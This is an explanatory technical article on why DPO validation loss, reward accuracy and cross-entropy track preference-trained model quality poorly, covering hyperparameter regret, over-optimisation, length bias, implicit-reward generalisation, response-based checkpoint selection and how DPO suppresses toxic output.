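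For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which means they would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. That gap was larger than DPO's 176-point gain over SFT at this size, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT checkpoint. Developers therefore need a way to tell good settings from bad ones, and validation loss is one of the easiest candidates to compute.

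To find out how much a developer would lose by choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss, Mahadik and colleagues used normalised regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. If the best score is 1.2, the worst is −1.8 and the chosen setting scores −0.3, the regret is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5.

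Choosing a setting by validation loss gave an average regret across the five model sizes of 0.50 on the fixed-answer benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven benchmarks. If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, picking at random would give an average regret of 0.5, so validation loss was about as useful as chance. At 0.6 billion parameters, choosing by validation loss gave the setting that scored worst on the chat benchmarks.

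Regret depends on a single choice per model, so the researchers also measured how well the loss ordered all the settings. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of settings and $d$ is the difference between a setting's rank by loss and its rank by quality. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. For example, if five settings, listed from lowest loss to highest, ranked third, second, fifth, first and fourth in quality, the squared differences would add up to 18 and ρ would be 0.1. The pooled correlations in the experiment were similar: 0.10 for the fixed-answer benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 for all eleven.

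The next table gives the correlations for each size. A positive value means that lower loss went with better results. The first two results columns average the correlations with individual benchmarks, and the other two give correlations with the combined score on all eleven.

| Model size | Settings | Chat benchmarks | Fixed-answer benchmarks | Combined score, all settings | Combined score, same β only |
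|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 4B | 18 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 8B | 15 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 14B | 17 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

Loss correlated moderately with chat quality at 1.7 and 14 billion parameters (0.50 and 0.47). Even at these sizes, another chat benchmark would have been a better guide, since the chat benchmarks correlated more strongly with each other (0.84 and 0.63). With only ten settings, a single rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

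Because β changes the scale of the DPO loss, comparing losses across values of β could hide a real relationship. Mahadik and colleagues therefore ranked the learning rates separately within each β and pooled the ranks (last column). For the largest model, this raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.67, so mixing scales probably explains much of the weak correlation there. It made little difference at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and for the smallest model the correlation became more negative. Each value of β had only a few learning rates, so these figures are imprecise.

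In the same test, reward accuracy on the training pairs had correlations of 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the three larger ones. A developer who tested reward accuracy on small models and then relied on it for an 8-billion-parameter model would have been misled.

### How far these results generalise

The quality measurements contain errors, which limit how closely any loss could match them. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the chat tests with a second AI judge from a different model family. The two judges' rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for the four larger models, but −0.27 for the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Because the judges disagreed about which models of that size were better, the failure of validation loss there is weak evidence against it. The two judges may also share biases, and the study did not include human ratings.

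The fixed-answer benchmarks often disagreed too, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.27, partly because they test different abilities. A setting that helps mathematics may harm common-sense reasoning, so no single loss could predict both. The low correlations for this group are therefore weaker evidence about DPO loss than those for chat.

Each setting had only one training run, and the loss analysis covered one model family and one preference dataset. The grid was also fairly narrow, and a loss might separate very bad settings from good ones but still fail to rank a group of reasonable ones.

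A preliminary experiment supports this explanation. Before building the grid, Mahadik and colleagues used a search algorithm to minimise validation loss, with 20 trials for each model size and values of β as high as 1. In this wider search, lower loss correlated with better results on the fixed-answer benchmarks, at 0.67 on average. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave a mean regret of only 0.16 on these benchmarks, and this was the best setting for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models.

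The same search was much less successful for chat. The average correlation was 0.16 and the mean regret 0.39. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that ranked first of 19 on the fixed-answer benchmarks ranked 16th on chat. Its learning rate was 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 65 times the rate that gave the best chat results in the main grid. The two experiments started from different SFT models, so the ratio is rough, but it suggests that minimising loss can lead to far larger updates than are best for chat quality.

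### Over-optimisation curves

Earlier experiments followed quality during training as well as at the end. In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They tested three objectives (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, and saved four intermediate checkpoints in each run. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

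The curve of win rate against KL divergence was hump-shaped. Quality improved as the policy first moved away from the reference, then declined as it moved further. Runs with a small β, which allows more movement, often had their best results after a quarter of an epoch. In those runs, training for the full epoch used four times as much data but increased the divergence and lowered the win rate.

The researchers fitted the curve with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

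$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ measures quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at $\ln d = a/b$, where $d$ is 2.72 times as large and the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall more strongly than this exact shape.

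Rafailov and colleagues also plotted loss and reward accuracy against win rate. For DPO and SLiC they found little or no relationship. For IPO, reward accuracy had a weak positive relationship with win rate, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. The result for reward accuracy is stronger evidence than the result for loss, because the runs used seven values of β and their losses were on different scales.

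Response length may help explain how a policy can fit preferences without writing better. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward could come from length alone. The share was largest for the 1-billion-parameter model, which also over-optimised soonest. Penalising length changed the quality curve but did not remove the decline, so length cannot be the only cause.

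Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded a similar decline in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during a single epoch of DPO, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both rose while the model's weights were close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy continued to rise but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so someone using the usual test for overfitting would have had no reason to stop training.

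The researchers tested whether the reference policy affects how closely ranking accuracy tracks win rate by multiplying the policy's contribution to the DPO margin by a factor γ. They trained models with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, where γ = 1 is ordinary DPO and γ = 0 removes the reference. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when γ was larger. The researchers suspect that a policy far from the reference loses some of the writing ability it acquired in pre-training. They measured win rates on prompts the models had seen in training, which makes the decline in win rate more surprising.

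Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on older datasets, and quality does not always decline early. In the 2026 Qwen3 experiments, the lowest β in the grid, 0.01, gave the best combined score at every model size after a full epoch. The larger models needed lower learning rates, which also limit how far a policy moves. An earlier checkpoint might have scored even higher, but the results show that a model can train for a full epoch with a small β and still score well.

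### When validation loss reaches its minimum too early

Using validation loss to decide when to stop would have made Chen and colleagues' run too long, but it can also end training too soon. In 2026, Barla and colleagues trained several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting models. With standard DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Across checkpoints, higher validation losses went with better win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint.

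A rising validation loss can mean only that the policy has become overconfident. Suppose it ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and 30% incorrectly, with margins of the same size in both groups. The table shows what happens as the margins grow.

| Size of each margin | Reward accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.624 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.727 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.949 |

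The loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, as it is with 70% agreement among annotators. As the margin grows further, the loss rises even though the policy still ranks the same pairs correctly. The loss would be the same whether the policy's responses improved or got worse during this time.

Results from an early DPO model show that overfitting can be harmless for a while. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) reported in *Zephyr* that their 7-billion-parameter model had almost perfect reward accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch. But more DPO training did not harm its chat scores, and their best version had trained for three epochs. Barla and colleagues later used a Zephyr SFT model as one of their starting points for DPO, and the win rate eventually fell there too. The two results are compatible if the damage begins only after the first few epochs.

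The best checkpoint came before the lowest validation loss in one experiment and probably after it in another, so it is hard to correct for this mismatch with a simple rule such as "stop slightly before the minimum".

### Step-like drops between epochs

When DPO runs for several epochs, the *training* loss often drops suddenly at the start of each new epoch and is fairly flat in between. The policy hardly changes between the last batch of one epoch and the first batch of the next, so the drop does not reflect a sudden improvement in the model.

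The drop occurs because the software computes each pair's loss just before training on that pair. In the first epoch, every batch contains new pairs, so the training loss is similar to a validation loss. From the second epoch on, the policy has already trained on every pair and partly memorised the labels.

Suppose that by the end of the first epoch the policy has a margin of 1 on 70% of new pairs and −1 on the other 30%, so its average loss on a new batch is 0.613. Suppose also that training on a pair raises that pair's margin by 1, and that the increase lasts. The first batch of the second epoch then has margins of 2 and 0, and its average loss is 0.297. The training loss halves within a few steps, although the policy would still have a loss of about 0.613 on new pairs.

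The size of the drop is therefore a rough measure of memorisation. SFT curves show the same steps for the same reason. Validation loss has no such steps because the policy never trains on the validation pairs, so plotting the two curves together helps identify the cause. The final training losses of a one-epoch run and a three-epoch run are also not comparable, because the longer run includes these drops. In the opening example, two such drops could account for most of the fall to 0.3 over three epochs.

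### Is cross-entropy a better guide?

People who are used to SFT may conclude that the DPO loss is unusually uninformative. Rafailov and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that earlier work on pre-training and instruction tuning found that loss tracked performance. The scale of cross-entropy also doesn't depend on β, so runs on the same data with the same tokens are directly comparable.

However, cross-entropy can also rank fine-tuned models wrongly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that their SFT models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch. Human raters still preferred models trained for longer, and the team chose its final SFT model by reward model score. In the later DPO-Shift experiment, models with very different cross-entropy on preferred responses had almost the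 same MT-Bench scores.

The reason, as with the DPO loss, is that cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts recorded data, not the quality of what it writes. In pre-training, as the loss falls by several nats per token, the model becomes much more capable. The loss differs much less between two SFT checkpoints, and a model can easily get better at answering while getting slightly worse at predicting someone else's wording.

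A loss based on the model's own responses should track quality better, and Zhang and Ranganath (2025) found some evidence that it does. They trained Pythia models with objectives that optimise win rate directly. At each step, the model being trained wrote a response, and a preference model compared it with one from the starting model. Training then made winning responses more likely while penalising KL divergence. RLHF is one of these objectives, and the losses for the others also correspond to win rate with a KL penalty.

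The experiment covered 72 combinations of dataset, objective, preference model and β. Runs with lower training loss tended to have a higher test win rate (p ≈ 0.00008). The paper does not report the correlation, but for 72 runs this p-value corresponds to about 0.45 in magnitude. None of the design choices tested predicted the win rate as well as the loss did, even though changing the objective or β also changed the loss's scale.

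A correlation of 0.45 is still much too weak to rank runs reliably, and several things made ranking easier here than in the Qwen3 experiments. The AI judge that measured the win rates had also labelled the training data, and in some runs it supplied the training signal directly. Many runs also failed badly, with win rates as low as 34%, and it is easier to identify a failed run from its loss than to choose between two good ones. The result supports the theoretical distinction between the two kinds of objective, but RLHF developers still need to test responses.

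These objectives did not produce consistently better models either. On OpenAssistant, Zhang and Ranganath compared observed win rates with those a perfectly trained policy should reach. SFT and DPO with a large β came close to their predicted values, while RLHF and DPO with a small β fell well short. RLHF's loss may be easier to interpret, but its objective is harder to optimise.

### Choosing checkpoints by their responses

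Zhang and Ranganath recommend that developers choose DPO checkpoints with measures other than loss, such as the win rate. To check quality during training, a developer can save checkpoints, have each one answer a set of prompts and ask a judge to compare the answers. This takes considerable but manageable computing time. In the Qwen3 and Llama experiments, all the benchmark tests, including those on intermediate checkpoints and with two judges, used about 40% as much computing time as the DPO training. Barla and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that early stopping is not an option because no one can monitor generation quality during training.

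Testing responses can also save computing time by showing which runs to abandon. Mahadik and colleagues tested checkpoints at regular intervals and compared the ranking of the settings at each checkpoint with the final ranking. The table gives the rank correlations after about 30% of training. The bottom row comes from a repeat of the experiment on UltraFeedback with nine settings per size.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
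|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset, all benchmarks | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

These early tests predicted the final benchmark ranking much better than the final validation loss did. The correlations were 0.85 for the early tests and 0.15 for the loss with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.63 and 0.05 with the largest model. Part of the advantage comes from using the same benchmarks both times, since a policy that suits the benchmark questions early on will probably still suit them later. The early scores are therefore good evidence of which run will do best on those benchmarks, but weaker evidence of what users will prefer.

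A developer who compares 16 settings by training them all to the end needs 16 full runs. Training each for 30% of the steps, testing the responses and continuing only the best four takes the equivalent of 16 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 7.6 full runs, plus the tests. In simulations based on their logged results, Mahadik and colleagues found that search methods which drop weak candidates in this way often beat random search when the search could last as long as eight full runs. When it could last only as long as one full run, no method was detectably better than random search, because there was no time to learn from the first results.

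Reusing the best setting from another model is less reliable than testing a model's own early checkpoints. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was almost the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion-parameter one, whereas testing the larger model's checkpoints after 30% of training identified its best final setting. Settings can also transfer poorly between datasets. For both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting on the main dataset was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback.

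The best learning rate also depends on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate with the best chat results was one tenth of the rate with the best fixed-answer results. Combining several chat benchmarks made the choice of rate more stable, but not completely stable. When the researchers resampled the four chat benchmarks, the rate that had originally scored best came first between 52% and 94% of the time, depending on model size.

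A developer who picks the best of many checkpoints on one benchmark will also tend to overestimate its quality, because the top score is partly due to luck. Barla and colleagues compared PEPO, their pessimistic variant of DPO, with two earlier methods on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO scored 76.1% and the earlier methods scored 70.7% and 69.7%. All three figures probably somewhat overestimate performance on new prompts, since the same benchmark appears to have been used both to choose the epoch and to measure the result. Running the final test on a separate set of prompts avoids this problem.

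Rankings from the earliest checkpoints can be misleading. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking after about 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with its final ranking, though this recovered to 0.72 by 30%. Three Llama models also varied. After 20% of training, the combined benchmark score already identified the best final setting for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it chose a slightly worse setting (a regret of 0.145) and did not identify the best until about 70% of the way through. Early tests are therefore safer for discarding the weakest settings than for choosing the best one.

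## What the preference pairs leave untested

Developers usually take validation pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the same annotators or AI judges labelled both sets, the prompts cover the same subjects, and the same models wrote the responses. A low validation loss shows that the policy has learned something that carries over to new pairs of this kind. But what it learned may not be what the developer intended, and may not carry over to prompts and responses unlike those in the dataset.

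### Equal losses and different behaviour

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the recorded responses. Suppose every prompt in a dataset is in English, and each response has the same probability under policies D and E, but D refuses a dangerous request in Portuguese and E complies. The two policies still have the same training loss, validation loss, reward margin and reward accuracy, because no pair contains a Portuguese prompt.

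Adding a few relevant pairs would barely change this. Suppose one validation pair in 1,000 contains such a request, with a margin of 2 for D and −3 for E. The losses on that pair are 0.127 and 3.049, but the average losses differ by only 0.003. Two training runs with different random seeds could easily differ by more.

### Length as an accidental target

Annotators who reward helpful answers may also reward long ones, since a longer answer often contains more information. The labels then favour both helpfulness and length, and the loss does not show which one the policy has learned. If the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons in a dataset, a policy that has learned only to favour length can reach a loss of 0.611 and a reward accuracy of 70%. It would do equally well on validation pairs, which have the same bias.

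Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on human comparisons of chatbot replies (HH-RLHF) and of forum-post summaries. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for chatbot replies. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

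A rough calculation shows how such a small bias could have such a large effect. If summary lengths follow normal distributions with the means and standard deviations that Park and colleagues report, and the two lengths in a pair are independent, the preferred summary is longer in about 56% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, the best implicit reward based on length alone adds 0.014 per token, which lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.683.

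To produce that reward, the policy's log-ratio must rise by 0.014/β nats for each extra token. Reweighting a normal distribution in this way raises its mean by the slope times the variance, which is 193 for the preferred summaries. If the reference policy's summaries have the same lengths as the preferred ones, the results are:

| β | Increase in log-ratio per extra token | Average length before training | Average length after training | DPO loss |
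|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 nats | 38 tokens | 43 tokens | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 nats | 38 tokens | 65 tokens | 0.683 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 nats | 38 tokens | 93 tokens | 0.683 |

The loss is the same in every row and barely below its starting value, but the summaries in the last row are nearly two and a half times as long as before. Real lengths are not normally distributed, and a real policy learns other features too, so the calculation supports only the direction and rough size of the effect.

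Park and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward followed length. They found little or no relationship on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers the trained policies generated. Validation pairs would not have revealed the problem, because it appeared mainly in responses longer than those in the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same kind of analysis when they found that length mattered most in their smallest model. They sampled responses $y$ to held-out prompts $x$ from each policy and fitted a line:

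$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the length in tokens, $\hat\gamma$ is the fitted slope and ε is the part that length does not explain. Length also explained more of the variation for policies that had stayed closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or can't move far from the reference.

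Part of the correlation would arise even if the policy had learned no preference for length. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, and it builds up token by token, so longer responses tend to have higher implicit rewards whatever the policy has learned. This could explain some of the difference between model sizes, since the smallest model also moved furthest from the reference, but it does not explain why length mattered more in policies that had moved less. The doubling of answer length is more direct evidence that DPO exaggerates the bias in the labels.

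### Testing the length explanation

If the extra length were a side effect of better answers, preventing it should make the answers worse. Park and colleagues tested this by adding $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the reward margin, where α sets the strength of the correction. With α at 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1, so its loss is 0.313 and its weight in the update is 0.269 instead of 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the loss starts at 1.313 and the weight is 0.731. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which greater length cannot explain the preference.

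The correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. When Park and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar lengths, the corrected ones had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. In the dialogue runs, standard DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked then. With the correction, the win rate rose steadily for two epochs and finished higher, with answers about half as long.

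GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and it also tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates it assigned had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. A developer who replaces the loss with a win rate may therefore keep the same bias. GPT-4's bias makes the steady win rates of the shorter answers more impressive, but it may also partly explain the early peak under standard DPO.

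Some evidence suggests that the labels are only part of the reason DPO-trained models write long responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training objective is itself sensitive to length. Its modified objective shortened responses by 10–40% while improving performance.

Later DPO models do not always show a large length effect. In 2026, Yao and colleagues compared their Mistral models with an older OpenAI model, with and without a statistical correction for length. The correction lowered the win rate from 96.0% to 93.2% for the model before preference training, and from 95.7% to 92.4% for the DPO model. DPO therefore added little to the length advantage in this test, although a stronger opponent might have revealed a larger difference.

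### Pairs from other datasets

A policy may also have learned the right preference but fail to apply it to unfamiliar text. One way to test this is to use the implicit reward to choose between responses from other datasets. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds an output layer to a language model and returns a score directly. They trained both kinds using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The training data was UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The table shows accuracy averaged over all nine combinations of model and training dataset.

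| | New pairs from the training dataset | Pairs from five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |

The implicit and explicit reward models were equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit model was more accurate on other datasets in all nine combinations. Both lost at least ten points of accuracy when the dataset changed, so the change affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

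Some datasets may be harder than others, so it is fairer to compare training sets on the same test set. On HH-RLHF pairs, the smallest model's implicit reward was 70.8% accurate after training on HH-RLHF, 56.8% after UltraFeedback and 52.4%, barely above chance, after Chatbot Arena. Different annotators may have had different preferences, in which case even a policy that had learned its training labels perfectly would disagree with the test labels.

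There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, the smallest model's implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the other datasets. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model.

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, found even lower accuracy when they tested two existing DPO models on five cleaned test sets from HH-RLHF. The implicit rewards ranked 34.5% to 67.7% of pairs correctly. The result is weaker evidence about DPO itself, because the comparison with other reward models did not hold the training data constant.

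The difference can matter when developers use a reward model to label new training pairs. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for two more rounds on such pairs. The first DPO training had raised its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. The two additional rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

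### New wording and new subjects

Lin and colleagues' main comparison mixed two kinds of unfamiliarity, new wording and new subjects. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, training six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On paraphrased or translated responses, the implicit reward was usually less accurate than an explicit reward model. On mathematics and programming it did as well or better, which counts against any general claim that DPO's implicit reward generalises poorly.

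A smaller experiment produced a more extreme failure. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training favoured four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Accuracy on these responses reached 100%, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward model's accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit reward's fell to about 2%, meaning that it almost always scored the paraphrased disagreement higher.

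A single-token example shows why a preference may not carry over to other words. Suppose a policy answers "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Never" 10%. Training favours "Yes" over "No" and changes only the unembeddings, so it raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and lowers that of "No" by 2. The new probabilities are 87% for "Yes", 9% for "Sure", 1% for "No" and 3% for "Never".

"Sure" and "Never" have both fallen to about 30% of their earlier probabilities, so their implicit rewards are equal. The implicit reward therefore does not distinguish the response that agrees with the statement from the one that disagrees, however low the loss on "Yes" and "No" becomes. Razin and colleagues proved this for single-token responses when the hidden states are fixed. With longer responses, the disagreeing response can receive the higher implicit reward. This can happen because making one agreeing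 phrase more likely takes probability from other agreeing phrases that fit the same place, while making a disagreeing phrase less likely frees probability for its alternatives.

Yet the policy in the example now agrees 96% of the time, up from 70%. A policy can therefore write what the developer wanted even if its implicit reward is inaccurate on unfamiliar responses. Accuracy on other datasets is a good test of the policy as a judge, but only indirect evidence about its own answers.

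### Recognising a good response without being able to write one

A model can also learn to rank responses accurately without being able to generate correct ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs in which the preferred response was a valid cycle and the dispreferred one was not. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. When asked to write a cycle, the trained model did not produce a single correct one, even for networks in the training data.

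A policy can provably favour every correct response over every incorrect one by a reward margin of δ while being at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy to write a correct response. With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still do so only once in 45 million, even though its loss is 0.313 on every pair and its reward accuracy is 100%.

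This gap matters most for tasks the model can rarely do before preference training. A chatbot that already writes many polite answers can learn to write them more often. But for a difficult proof or program, the preferred response may come from a stronger model, and held-out accuracy does not show whether the model being trained can produce anything like it.

### Improvements that do carry over

Preference training often changes behaviour well beyond what its pairs cover. For example, it improved Apertus 1.5 in thinking mode, which the training never used. Yao and colleagues also saw gains carry over to new prompts with DMAPO, their method of training on a small set of strictly filtered responses. They compared DMAPO's answers with SimPO's on 129 held-out prompts and on 200 prompts from a separate collection of chatbot conversations. With GPT-4o as the judge, DMAPO led by 23.3 percentage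 points (wins minus losses) on the first set and by 24.0 points on the second. Its leads over two other methods were slightly smaller on the second set than on the first but still above 25 points.

These comparisons show that one method's advantage over others carried over, but not whether that method improved on the original model. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions, the original model's accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 57.3% after DMAPO and 54.9% after ordinary DPO. However, the same DPO model scored 1.75 points out of ten lower than the original in mathematics on MT-Bench. MT-Bench has only ten mathematics questions, but the drop is large enough to suggest that an improvement in one ability can carry over while another ability declines.

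### Whether training removes a behaviour or bypasses it

A policy may stop producing unwanted text because it has lost the ability, or because training has made that ability less active. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tried to tell which had happened by comparing GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, before and after DPO.

The researchers focused on the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current hidden state, and a value vector, which the neuron adds to the hidden state in proportion to that response. Some value vectors make insults and swear words more likely. To find these vectors, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden states, then searched for value vectors that pointed in a similar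 direction to the classifier's weight vector.

The DPO training used 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2's ordinary continuation was the preferred response, and a continuation steered towards toxicity was the dispreferred one. Training ran until the validation loss converged, after about 6,000 pairs. The model was then tested on 1,199 prompts from another dataset, chosen because they provoke very toxic text. A repeat of the test used the DPO-trained model with seven of the toxic neurons' key vectors made ten times as large.

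| | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven key vectors enlarged | 0.458 | 23.3 |

The second row is further evidence that preference training generalises, because Wikipedia sentences are very different from the test prompts. The third row shows that the improvement was easy to reverse. DPO had left the toxic vectors almost unchanged, but small changes in earlier layers had shifted the hidden states so they matched the toxic keys less closely. For example, if the match between a hidden state and a key falls from 2 to 0.2, the neuron's response drops from 1.95 to 0.12. Making the key ten times as large restores the match to 2.

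*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes part of this explanation. In several pre-DPO models, the study set the activations of only the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity to their post-DPO values. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore involve other neurons, so reduced activation of the toxic neurons cannot be the main explanation. The result does not show that DPO removed the ability to write toxic text, and it is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that a small edit can restore toxic output.

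That edit required access to the model's weights, so it does not show that an ordinary user could get the same text with a prompt. Small changes to the weights also do not prove that the change in behaviour is shallow, since many small changes can have a large combined effect. A better test would compare the DPO model with one pre-trained without toxic text. If both needed the same amount of retraining to become toxic, the claim that DPO leaves the ability in place would be much weaker.

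The converged validation loss could not have shown whether the policy had lost its toxic vectors or merely avoided activating them. Both kinds of policy could give the recorded continuations the same probabilities, and so have the same loss, yet respond very differently to further training.
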